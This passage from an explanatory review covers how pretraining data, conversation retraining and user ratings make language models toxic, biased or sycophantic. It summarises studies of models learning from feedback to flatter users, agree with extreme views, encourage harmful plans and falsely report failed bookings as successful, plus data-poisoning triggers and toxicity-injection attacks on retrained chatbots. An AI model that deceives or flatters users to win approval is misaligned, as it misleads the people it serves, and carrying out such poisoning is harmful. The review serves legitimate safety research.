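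The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers scored their output only with Perspective, which often misses subtler hostility. A model trained on a lot of 4chan might learn in post-training to avoid 4chan's vocabulary but still express some of the opinions found there, and Perspective would then rate it as less toxic because of the vocabulary. The researchers also didn't run paired tests for social bias. The result is a good argument against assuming that every toxic post in pretraining makes the finished assistant worse, but it doesn't show that developers should seek out more of them.

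### Which sources made earlier models toxic

Li and colleagues were responding to a tradeoff that Longpre and colleagues had found two years before. Longpre's team pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion weights on different selections of data. Those trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic continuations, but they were also the worst at recognizing toxicity after fine-tuning for that task. Their scores on question answering suffered too. The strictest toxicity filter lowered them by 2.7% on average, although the mildest made almost no difference. (Other researchers had found that such filters can also make models worse at the language of underrepresented communities.)

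A quality filter that removed text unlike Wikipedia, books and similar sources produced models that answered questions better but wrote more toxic continuations. Books may be part of the reason, because they scored well on quality but were the most profane and sexually explicit source in the Pile, another open collection that the researchers used.

Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from the Pile and trained a new model on the rest. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of how much users' posts contribute:

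| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Change in toxic generation score |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2 |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −5.2 |
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 26.9% | −2.1 |

Removing the social sources changed almost nothing, while removing books or OpenWeb noticeably lowered toxicity. Posts may still matter, because the social sources were only 1.2% of the text and the Pile's creators had already excluded some material as too toxic or explicit. The test was therefore very different from adding 10% 4chan data. The researchers could also afford only one training run per model, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

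Another reason to interpret the OpenWeb result cautiously is that RealToxicityPrompts, one of the tests used to calculate the score, draws on Reddit-linked pages like those in OpenWeb. Removing OpenWeb therefore probably removed the training text that most resembled the test.

### Larger models in 2026

More recent experiments use larger models but address slightly different questions. Minder and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, about 20 times as much text as Li's team used. One model learned from all the documents, and another from all but the harmful ones. For others, the researchers inserted short comments into about a tenth of the documents, including all the harmful ones. In these comments, an assistant persona reflected on the text in light of a written set of values.

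The models trained on these comments resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) better than both the ordinary and the filtered model. Those that saw the comments from the start of pretraining also made safer choices in moral dilemmas. In a smaller version of the experiment, a model that learned from the comments but not from the harmful documents did only about as well as an ordinary model on a test of the written values. That fits the idea that a model can benefit from reading bad text in the right setting. But none of these tests measured toxic language, so they support Li's result only indirectly.

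Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, measured toxicity in models of about 7 billion parameters. They had a language model rewrite a hate speech dataset to remove the abuse while keeping much of the meaning, then trained existing models further on the result. For LLaMA2-7B, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 59% to 16%. However, the model's text became duller and less fluent, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 40.9% to 38.6%.

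This shows that further training on rewritten posts can lower toxicity in a larger model. The comparison is with the same model before that training, so it doesn't measure how much harm the original posts would have done in pretraining. The test is also circular, since Shao and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose among the rewritten texts and to score the models' output.

In their study, OPT-6.7B had a 79% chance of a toxic continuation before any treatment, while LLaMA2-7B and Falcon-7B were both at 59%. Social media posts may have contributed to the gap, since OPT's developers had added social media data to the Pile, as Longpre and colleagues note. But the three models differ in many other ways, so I would treat this as a reason to test whether posts increase toxicity rather than as a finding that they do.

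### Short, popular posts from X

Posts don't have to be hateful to weaken a model's safety training. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four post-trained models and trained them further on posts from X. The "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while the control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. Afterwards, every model got the same brief training on instructions.

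For one of the four, Llama 3 8B, the researchers varied the proportion of junk:

| Measure | No posts from X | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions answered correctly, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Risk score on harmful requests (AdvBench) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| "Psychopathy" on a personality test | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

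Accuracy on science questions falls steadily as the junk share rises. The safety score jumps between 20% and 50% junk and changes little after that. The personality score is harder to interpret, since most of its rise from 2.2 to 39.7 came from training on X posts that included no junk.

Xing and colleagues also sorted the posts by GPT-4o-mini's assessment of their content instead of by length and popularity. Training on only the good posts raised the AdvBench score from 61.4 to 83.8, and training on only the bad ones raised it to 84.4. Further training of almost any sort can weaken a model's safety training, and in this version of the experiment the quality of the posts made almost no difference to the size of that effect.

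Length mattered more than popularity. Training on short posts instead of long ones, regardless of popularity, raised the AdvBench score from 61.2 to 89.8, while choosing popular posts over unpopular ones, regardless of length, raised it only from 64.8 to 71.2. Most of the wrong answers on the science questions came when a model skipped its reasoning, which it could plausibly have learned to do from very short texts.

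The damage was hard to undo. The junk-trained model still did 17.4 points worse on AdvBench than the original model after training on up to 50,000 instruction examples, which had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk.

AdvBench tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, and the personality test is multiple choice. Neither measures how often a model uses insults or slurs in ordinary replies. The study is therefore evidence that social media posts can weaken safeguards, but not that they make a model write like social media users. It also covers only extra training after a model is finished, and the same posts might have a much smaller effect when scattered through trillions of tokens of original pretraining.

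### When a few hundred documents are enough

Even in a huge collection, a small number of posts can change some of a model's behaviors. This is easy to miss when the dose is given as a percentage, as it is in all the experiments so far. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of pretraining "poisoning", which means deliberately planting text to change what a model does. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that about 250 planted documents were enough to change a model's behavior at every size.

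The experiment tested for gibberish, not toxicity. The models wrote normally until a prompt contained a particular phrase, then produced meaningless text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The effect was about the same, even though these shares differed by a factor of more than 20. The attack failed with 100 documents.

A likely reason is that the phrase hardly ever appears outside the planted documents, so the model learns nearly everything about what follows it from them, however much other text there is. A few hostile posts have less effect on general tone, because thousands of civil ones outweigh them as examples of what follows a common opening such as "I think that". The share in the earlier formula should therefore be a share of the whole collection for common openings, but of only the documents containing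 the opening for rare ones.

This could matter for bias against small groups. If a village or a minor religious sect appears in only 300 documents and most of them come from one hostile forum, adding a billion pages about other subjects won't correct the bias. This is an extrapolation that the poisoning study didn't test. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviors, such as getting around safeguards. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a related effect, in which a phrase made the model switch from English to German.

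### Pictures and their captions

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text. The best-known open source of such pairs is LAION, a series of datasets that link to images across the web and use the descriptions that came with them as captions. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe audited an early release of 400 million pairs in *Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes* (2021) and found all three kinds of content named in the title. *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), by Birhane and other colleagues, compared that release with one of about 2 billion pairs and found that the rate of hateful content in the captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset.

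An audit of a dataset doesn't show what a model trained on it will generate. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how unsafe training pictures affect a model's output. They trained the same image model on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, which included violence, nudity and weapons as well as hate. They then generated 10,000 images with each model, 90% of them from prompts chosen to elicit unsafe results.

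| Unsafe pictures in training | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% |

Unsafe training pictures made the model more likely to comply with a bad prompt but had no measurable effect for users who gave other prompts. Friedrich and colleagues describe the second row as a 17-fold amplification, because 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe and 20.6% of the output was. I find that misleading, because the model trained on no unsafe pictures already gave 16.6% unsafe output. The unsafe pictures therefore account for about four percentage points.

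Here the amount of unsafe output depended on the share of unsafe pictures in the training collection rather than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the collection held 8 million pictures, and 26.2% when it held 1 million. This would make sense if many ordinary pictures of similar things dilute the effect of the unsafe ones, which wouldn't happen with a phrase that appears nowhere else.

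The study found no clear trend for hateful images. Nudity and sexual content rose most reliably with the share of unsafe images in the training data. The researchers suggest that a model needs nude training images to draw nudity well, whereas whether a scene humiliates someone depends on context, and the part of the system that interprets the prompt may matter more than the training images. The main experiment also used synthetic training images. When the researchers used real web images and filtered out the unsafe ones, 23.1% of the output was still unsafe. The experiment is therefore good evidence about explicit pictures but weak evidence about the hateful material that the LAION audits found.

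Researchers also disagree about how much image models exaggerate the imbalances in their training data. Several studies found that they do, for example by drawing a higher proportion of doctors as men than the training pictures contain. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's output with its training data, LAION, and at first found the same exaggeration. It then argued that most of this apparent exaggeration came from a mismatch between the captions in the training data and the prompts in the test.

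Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of doctors, 60 of men and 40 of women. People tend to mention what they find unusual, so 30 of the women are captioned "female doctor", while the other 10 women and all the men are captioned "doctor". Men then make up 60 of the 70 pictures captioned "doctor", or 86%. A model that draws men 86% of the time when asked for "a doctor" is accurately reproducing what "doctor" meant in the captions, although it seems to amplify the 60% in the dataset. When Seshadri and colleagues compared prompts with training captions that resembled them, most of the amplification went away.

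I think this explanation of the cause is right, at least for the occupations the paper studied. The cause makes little difference to someone who asks for a picture of a doctor and gets a man nearly every time, but it matters more to a developer trying to fix the problem. Adding pictures of women won't help much if their captions all say "female doctor". The developer would also have to change the captions to correct for their writers' habit of noting when a doctor is a woman.

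## Retraining a chatbot on its conversations with users

After pretraining and releasing a chatbot, a company can keep training it by periodically fine-tuning it on its recent conversations with users. This is called conversation retraining, or dialog-based learning in some papers. Its main attraction is that users produce new dialogues for free, on whatever subjects currently interest them, while paying people to write thousands every few months is expensive.

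### From a conversation to an updated chatbot

The developer collects the chatbot's conversations with users since the last update, and a program splits them into training examples. Each example has a context, usually a few consecutive turns, and a target, which is the turn that came next. The developer decides whose turns can serve as targets and filters out examples that look poor or toxic. Fine-tuning then makes the chatbot more likely to produce each remaining target when given its context. The updated chatbot replaces the old one, and its conversations are used in the next round of training.

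How toxic a retrained chatbot becomes depends a lot on which turns are used as training targets. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which uses only the users' turns. Training on the chatbot's own replies would reinforce the mistakes in them, while a user's turn is at least something a person would say.

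Developers of assistants commonly mask the users' turns in training, so the chatbot sees a user's insult as context but isn't trained to produce it. If the chatbot is trained to produce the users' turns as well, the insult becomes an example of how to answer the chatbot's previous message, which was probably polite.

Training a chatbot on users' turns exposes it to far more toxicity than training it on its own replies. In an experiment by Weeks and colleagues, a small chatbot with no previous conversations with toxic users gave toxic replies to 0.64% of toxic messages. If 1,000 people each insulted that chatbot once, training on their turns would give it 1,000 toxic messages to imitate, compared with about six from training on its own replies.

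The public evidence doesn't clearly link retraining on conversations to any of the offensive replies from three well-known chatbots that people often cite as warnings about learning from users.

### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The company wanted it to write like a 19-year-old American and to learn from the people it talked to. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist, before Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours later.

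Weeks and colleagues cite Tay as an example of a chatbot retrained on its conversations with users, but Microsoft published very little about how Tay worked. The company blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It did not say what the vulnerability was, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016).

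Some of Tay's offensive tweets may have involved no learning, because people asked it to repeat what they had written and it did. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a post on a personal blog, argues that Tay did this because of a scripted rule left over from an open-source chatbot library, not because users had taught it anything. The argument relies on outsiders' reconstruction of the software, and the public still doesn't know whether the repetition was built in or learned.

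Repeating users' words can't explain every tweet Tay posted. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Retraining on hostile tweets could have produced that answer, but so could hostile messages earlier in the same exchange or something in Tay's original training data. Neither of the last two explanations requires Tay's weights to have changed after launch.

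### Iruda

The South Korean startup Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. Malicious users sexualized the chatbot, which also made discriminatory remarks about homosexuality, disabled people and women, as Asia Economy reported in *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service Suspension"... Statement Scheduled for This Afternoon*.

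Iruda's replies came from private messages on the messaging app KakaoTalk, which people had supplied to two of Scatter Lab's older services, Text At and Science of Love. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that the company had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people. The regulator also found that the company had put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, from which Iruda selected its replies.

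An offensive reply from Iruda was therefore probably something a real young woman had once typed to someone she knew. Friends insult each other as jokes, but the same message can be far more hurtful when a program sends it to a stranger. Iruda had the same weakness as a chatbot retrained on users' turns, since people's own words became its output. The problem was easier to fix in Iruda, though, because a developer can delete a bad message from a database but can't simply delete its influence from a model's weights.

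The commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in April 2021 for eight violations of privacy law. Users had accepted terms that mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission considered this too vague for them to expect that their messages would be used for a chatbot. It also found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses before training. Scatter Lab had earlier said the opposite, according to Asia Economy's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. The company had also posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, revealing 22 first names and 34 locations.

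These findings concern privacy, and the Forum's summary has no figures for how many of the 100 million messages were abusive or how often Iruda chose an abusive one. Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab decided to discard both the database and the trained model. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded users up to 400,000 won each. Hogan Lovells' *South Korea* lists the judgment as under appeal.

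### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot with 175 billion weights, to the public. At launch, Meta (2022) warned that the chatbot could make rude or offensive comments. Users could give a reply a thumbs-down and mark it as, for example, off-topic, nonsensical or rude. According to Input, they also had to promise not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. Information Age reported that BlenderBot 3 nevertheless repeated antisemitic stereotypes and claimed that Donald Trump was still president.

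A few days after the launch, Meta (2022) reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 chatbot messages as inappropriate (about 290), 1.36% as nonsensical (about 3,500) and 1% as off-topic. The Decoder's *Blenderbot 3* gives a slightly higher figure of 0.16% for unfriendly or inappropriate replies, from an initial analysis of the demo.

Flags probably undercount offensive replies, because only 25% of participants gave feedback. Meta doesn't make clear whether the 260,000 messages include those that the other 75% saw. If they do, and if everyone received offensive replies equally often, the real rate would be about 0.44%. It would be higher if the people who gave feedback left some offensive replies unflagged.

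These rates also describe BlenderBot 3 before Meta retrained it on the demo's conversations, so its offensive replies must have had other causes. Meta planned to use the conversations to improve the chatbot. ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* describes the follow-up and reports more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from American adults who chose to share them. The researchers paid crowdworkers to help interpret this data.

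### An experiment with toxic users

In laboratory experiments with two chatbots, Weeks and colleagues measured the effect of retraining by varying how many users were toxic and keeping everything else the same. They made the smaller chatbot by fine-tuning a language model with 140 million weights on 13,118 everyday conversations from websites for learners of English. The other was an early BlenderBot with 400 million weights, which Facebook had fine-tuned on dialogues selected to show personality, knowledge and empathy.

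Each chatbot held 24,000 conversations of ten turns with other chatbots that played the users. In a chosen share of the conversations, an automated agent posing as a user inserted toxic messages. The researchers tried three sources for these messages:

- abusive tweets, which they drew at random from a dataset
- a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments, which responded to the conversation
- a general language model with an instruction to reply rudely

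They then fine-tuned each chatbot on the users' turns. They repeated this five times with different random halves of the data and tested every retrained version on 1,000 clean and 1,000 toxic inputs. The table shows the toxic response rates when the toxic messages came from the Reddit-trained chatbot, which was the most effective source in most comparisons.

| Contaminated share of conversations | Small chatbot, clean inputs | Small chatbot, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, clean inputs | BlenderBot, toxic inputs |
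|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 9.58% | 0.20% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 24.38% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 40.06% |

Contaminating 1% of the conversations had almost no effect on how the chatbots answered polite people, but made them much more likely to answer insults with insults. The likely reason is the same as for rare phrases in pretraining. The training data still contained many polite responses to polite messages, but insults appeared almost only in the contaminated conversations, where more insults usually followed.

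The source of the toxic messages also mattered a lot. At a 30% contaminated share, random tweets raised the small chatbot's rate on clean inputs to only 1.5%, compared with 22% for messages from the Reddit-trained chatbot. Weeks and colleagues suggest that toxic replies are easier to learn when they fit the conversation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the language model told to be rude also responded to the conversation, yet its messages produced a rate of only 2.0%. On toxic inputs at a 1% share, random tweets led to a higher rate than the Reddit-trained chatbot's messages did (13.8% against 9.6%).

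BlenderBot was more resistant than the small chatbot, especially on clean inputs. The researchers suspect that its training on empathetic dialogue protected it, which is plausible but untested. The two chatbots also differed in size and retraining settings, and either difference could have affected the result.

All these rates are probably too low. The classifier that scored the replies had 95.8% precision and 65.9% recall. If it performed equally well on chatbot replies, the true rates would be about 1.45 times the measured ones, and the small chatbot's 22% would be about 32%.

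### Who receives the toxic replies

The overall effect depends on how many toxic messages a chatbot receives. If *q* is the share of inputs that are toxic, then

overall rate = (1 − q) × rate on clean inputs + q × rate on toxic inputs

Suppose 5% of inputs are toxic, which is within the range that classifiers found in public chat collections. Without contamination, the small chatbot's overall rate would be 0.05 × 0.64%, or about 0.03%. With 1% of its training conversations contaminated, the rate would be

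0.95 × 0.12% + 0.05 × 9.58% ≈ 0.6%

That is almost 20 times as high, but about 80% of the toxic replies would go to people who had sent a toxic message. With 30% contamination, the overall rate would be about 24%, and 87% of the toxic replies would go to civil users. A developer who tested the chatbot only on polite messages could easily miss mild contamination.

The 5% example may overstate the effect of everyday rudeness. The researchers wanted inputs that were likely to provoke toxic replies from the chatbots, so they took the toxic test inputs from Reddit threads in which someone had written a toxic response.

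### Hostility toward a single subject

Weeks and colleagues also tested whether toxic users could make a chatbot hostile only when a message contained a particular word, since an attacker may prefer a chatbot that is polite most of the time. When 10% of conversations were contaminated, the small chatbot gave toxic replies to 75% of otherwise clean messages containing the word and 1.3% of clean messages without it. When 1% were contaminated, the attack had almost no effect.

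BlenderBot resisted this attack when the toxic messages varied, with a rate of 6.5% at the 10% share, but the rate was 71% when the messages were more alike. Repetition seems to make the association easier to learn, though it also makes the attack easier to detect. The attacks did not noticeably reduce automatic conversation-quality scores, so those scores would not reveal the problem.

The researchers warn that an attacker could use this method to make a chatbot abusive about gender or minority groups. A similar association might arise without an attacker. If most users who mention a small group despise it, the chatbot would learn from their messages to respond with contempt whenever that group comes up. The experiment didn't test this, but it is probably the easiest way for retraining on conversations to produce social bias.

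### What filters removed

Filtering worked well against toxic users who didn't try to avoid it. The next table shows the effect when toxic messages from the Reddit-trained chatbot contaminated 30% of conversations.

| Filter | Small chatbot, clean inputs | Small chatbot, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, clean inputs | BlenderBot, toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 40.06% |
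| Researchers' classifier, on training data | 0.00% | 5.86% | 0.00% | 2.22% |
| Perspective API, on training data | 0.04% | 10.86% | 1.42% | 10.80% |
| Researchers' classifier, on training data and replies | 0.00% | 5.42% | 0.12% | 1.02% |

The researchers' classifier looks better than Perspective API partly because the same classifier scored the final replies. The Perspective results don't have this problem, and they still show a large reduction.

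Both filters left some toxicity in replies to toxic inputs. The researchers' classifier caught 96.7% of the toxic examples for the small chatbot, so if 30% of examples are toxic, about 1% of the data is still toxic after filtering. In the earlier experiment, contaminating 1% of conversations raised the rate of toxic replies to toxic inputs to 9.6%, so a remaining rate of around 6% isn't surprising.

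How many toxic messages a classifier catches depends heavily on its threshold and training data. Perspective caught only 17.3% of them at the recommended threshold of 0.9, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5. When they trained their own classifier on insults but no other kind of toxic language, the share it caught fell from 96.7% to 70.1% for the small chatbot and from 95.8% to 59.8% for BlenderBot.

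They also tried keeping the toxic examples but labeling them as toxic, then asking the chatbot for clean replies. This worked about as well as removing the examples: the small chatbot gave toxic replies to 6.6% of toxic inputs, and BlenderBot to 2.1%. But determined attackers weakened all of these defenses, sometimes severely.

### From the laboratory to a commercial chatbot

The experiment used simulated users because exposing real people to abusive chatbots would be unethical and expensive. Real users would vary more, since some would leave after an insult, others would argue, and few would be abusive in every message. The two chatbots were also tiny by current standards and had no post-training comparable to a modern assistant's. The results show how contamination can spread through this kind of training, but the percentages don't apply to today's products.

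Contaminating 1% of conversations is also much harder at commercial scale. If a company retrained on 100 million conversations, an attacker would have to contaminate a million. Weeks and colleagues didn't model user accounts, so their attackers never faced bans, limits on new accounts or reduced weight for untrusted users. But ordinary users can be hostile without coordinating, and even the lowest estimate of the share of user messages in WildChat that were toxic was well above 1%.

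Some commercial products train on their conversations with users. Weeks and colleagues name ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot with more than 10 million downloads. How much of their result applies to ChatGPT depends on which turns in a conversation the model is trained to produce, and OpenAI doesn't specify this.

### Learning from what a user says next

More recent methods use a person's message mainly as evidence about the reply before it. If someone responds "could you add some numbers?", the reply probably should have included numbers.

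In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for such messages in WildChat. In about 26.5% of user messages, users tried the same task again and gave feedback, while only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of user messages were retries with feedback. The researchers call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction, and it has two versions.

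In the first version, the model reads the user's follow-up and rewrites its earlier reply. Preference training then teaches the model to favor the rewrite over the original. The second version also covers requests that received no follow-up. The model writes 64 possible replies, and a reward model chooses the best and the worst using a short summary of what that user seems to like. The model writes every reply it trains on, so a user's insult doesn't directly become a training target.

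A user's wishes can still influence training. Someone who responds "stop being diplomatic, what are those people really like?" is asking for a more prejudiced answer, and a compliant rewrite would teach the model to give one. Jin and colleagues include an instruction that rewrites must follow safety and ethical guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. To avoid harmful follow-ups, they also discard any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original.

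Training on filtered rewrites raised Llama-3.1-8B's score in a simulated user evaluation by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 points without the filtering. The evaluation measures how well replies follow instructions and suit the user, and the researchers report no toxicity or safety benchmark. They say little about hostile users, except that attempts to bypass safeguards are useful information that needs careful handling. Their experiments used a fixed set of conversations, so users could not exploit the updated model and influence a second round of training.

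Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both the rewrite and the reward model. In their method, self-distillation, the model calculates the probability of each token in its old reply twice. The first calculation uses only the conversation up to that reply, and the second also includes the user's next message. The learning signal for token *i* is

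Aᵢ = log [P(token i | conversation, next message, earlier tokens) ÷ P(token i | conversation, earlier tokens)]

Training makes tokens with a positive value more likely and tokens with a negative value less likely. Suppose a model begins a work email with "Hey" and the user asks for a more formal tone. If the probability of "Hey" falls from 30% to 3% when that request is included in the model's input, the value is log 0.1, or about −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to begin such emails with "Hey". If the user instead asks about something unrelated, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the message changes the model very little.

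The same calculation applies when a user asks for cruelty. If the model would comply within the conversation, the polite words in its earlier reply get negative values, and training makes it less polite even when no one asks for cruelty. If post-training keeps its tone steady despite such requests, the values stay near zero. Under this formula, hostile users could change a model's behavior most where its safety training is already weak.

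Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on about 14,000 conversations from a curated part of WildChat. The benefits were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, for instance. When the model was trained on a random, uncurated sample of the same size, the score rose to 50.7. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, didn't change. The researchers report no toxicity benchmark.

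In another test, a simulated user who liked short, casual answers preferred the retrained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Adapting this quickly is useful for harmless style preferences, but the experiment doesn't show whether a user could make a model insulting as quickly.

The researchers warn more explicitly than Jin's team that users could reward misleading or rule-breaking replies and gradually steer a model toward unsafe behavior. They write that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". One possible safeguard is to add principles to the prompt containing the user's next message, so that the model interprets a hostile request differently.

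Both teams took their conversations from WildChat. Measuring how often the models gave toxic responses before and after training would have been a fairly easy way to find out whether WildChat's toxic messages did any harm.

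## Users' ratings as a training signal

When a user gives an answer a thumbs-up, the developer learns that the user liked it, but the model gets no new text to copy. Users who only rate answers therefore can't make a chatbot abusive by writing abusive messages, but if they reward biased or toxic answers, training on their ratings will make such answers more common.

### From ratings to behavior

Companies collect ratings mainly by showing someone two answers to the same request and asking which is better, or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. The ratings come from both paid annotators and ordinary users.

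The usual next step is to train a reward model on the comparisons. It reads a request and an answer and produces one number, the reward. As Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, explains, developers commonly relate rewards to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) ÷ [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. If 75% of people choose A, its reward should be about 1.1 higher than B's. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change them.

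The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its earlier behavior. In the ideal case, the result is

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp[(r_A − r_B) ÷ β]

where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is small, a slight difference in reward can change the assistant's behavior a lot.

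Some methods, such as direct preference optimization and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), don't use a reward model. KTO can learn from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How a minority can change the answer, or disappear

In a hypothetical example, 100 people compare a joke that stereotypes a nationality with a harmless one. Twenty of them love the stereotyped joke and always choose it. The other 80 hardly care, and split 45 to 35 in favor of the harmless joke. The stereotyped joke wins by 55 votes to 45, so its reward is about 0.2 higher. If the assistant used to tell both jokes equally often and β is 0.1, it will tell the stereotyped one 88% of the time after training. A fifth of the raters have changed which joke everyone is more likely to hear, and training has made the stereotyped joke's share much larger than its 55% of the votes.

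Suppose instead that the other 80 people do care, and 72 of them choose the harmless joke while 8 choose the stereotyped one. The stereotyped joke now loses by 28 to 72, and the trained assistant will almost never tell it. The reward model learns that people choose this joke 28% of the time. It would learn the same thing if each of the 100 raters had a 28% chance of choosing the joke, so the average doesn't show that 20 of them always want it.

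Those 20 people can still influence the assistant if their messages contain clues to what they like. Rewards depend on the request as well as the answer, so training can favor the stereotyped joke for people who write like them and the harmless joke for everyone else. This would barely change the toxicity rate averaged over all users.

### Preference data that rewards agreement

Most research on the harm that ratings can do concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all five were sycophantic. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, for instance, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

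To find out whether ratings encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset and had GPT-4 compare them on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal.

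The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they used it to score a persuasive answer that endorsed the user's mistake against a correct one. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still lost 45% of the time. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by picking each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

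Using this reward model to select answers or train the assistant had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the model picked the best of up to 32 answers, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the assistant became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to what the user seemed to want. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers probably contributed too.

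A year later, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* that a different reward model, Starling-RM, had little effect on sycophancy. They asked Starling-LM, an assistant trained with it, for feedback on poems. The feedback was more positive than usual 70% of the time when the user claimed to like the poem, and 7% of the time when the user claimed to dislike it. The assistant was very sycophantic, but it had been only slightly less so before training with Starling-RM. Using Starling-RM to pick the best of several answers even reduced sycophancy.

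Starling-RM learned only from another AI's preferences, which might explain the difference, although that AI was sycophantic too. Starling-RM may also have been too small to learn to favor sycophancy. When Papadatos and Freedman repeated the test with UltraRM, a larger reward model trained partly on human preferences, picking the highest-scoring answers did increase sycophancy. The effect of ratings therefore depends on the reward model and how the developer uses it. These results all come from models that are now old.

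### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used ratings from language models that played the users. Llama 3 8B, a model with ordinary safety training, talked to these simulated users and collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained it on the ratings with KTO, then had the new version talk to the simulated users again. They repeated this until the users' satisfaction stopped rising.

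| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about a booking error | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good short-term experience after making it | To leave out the drawbacks |
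| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights.

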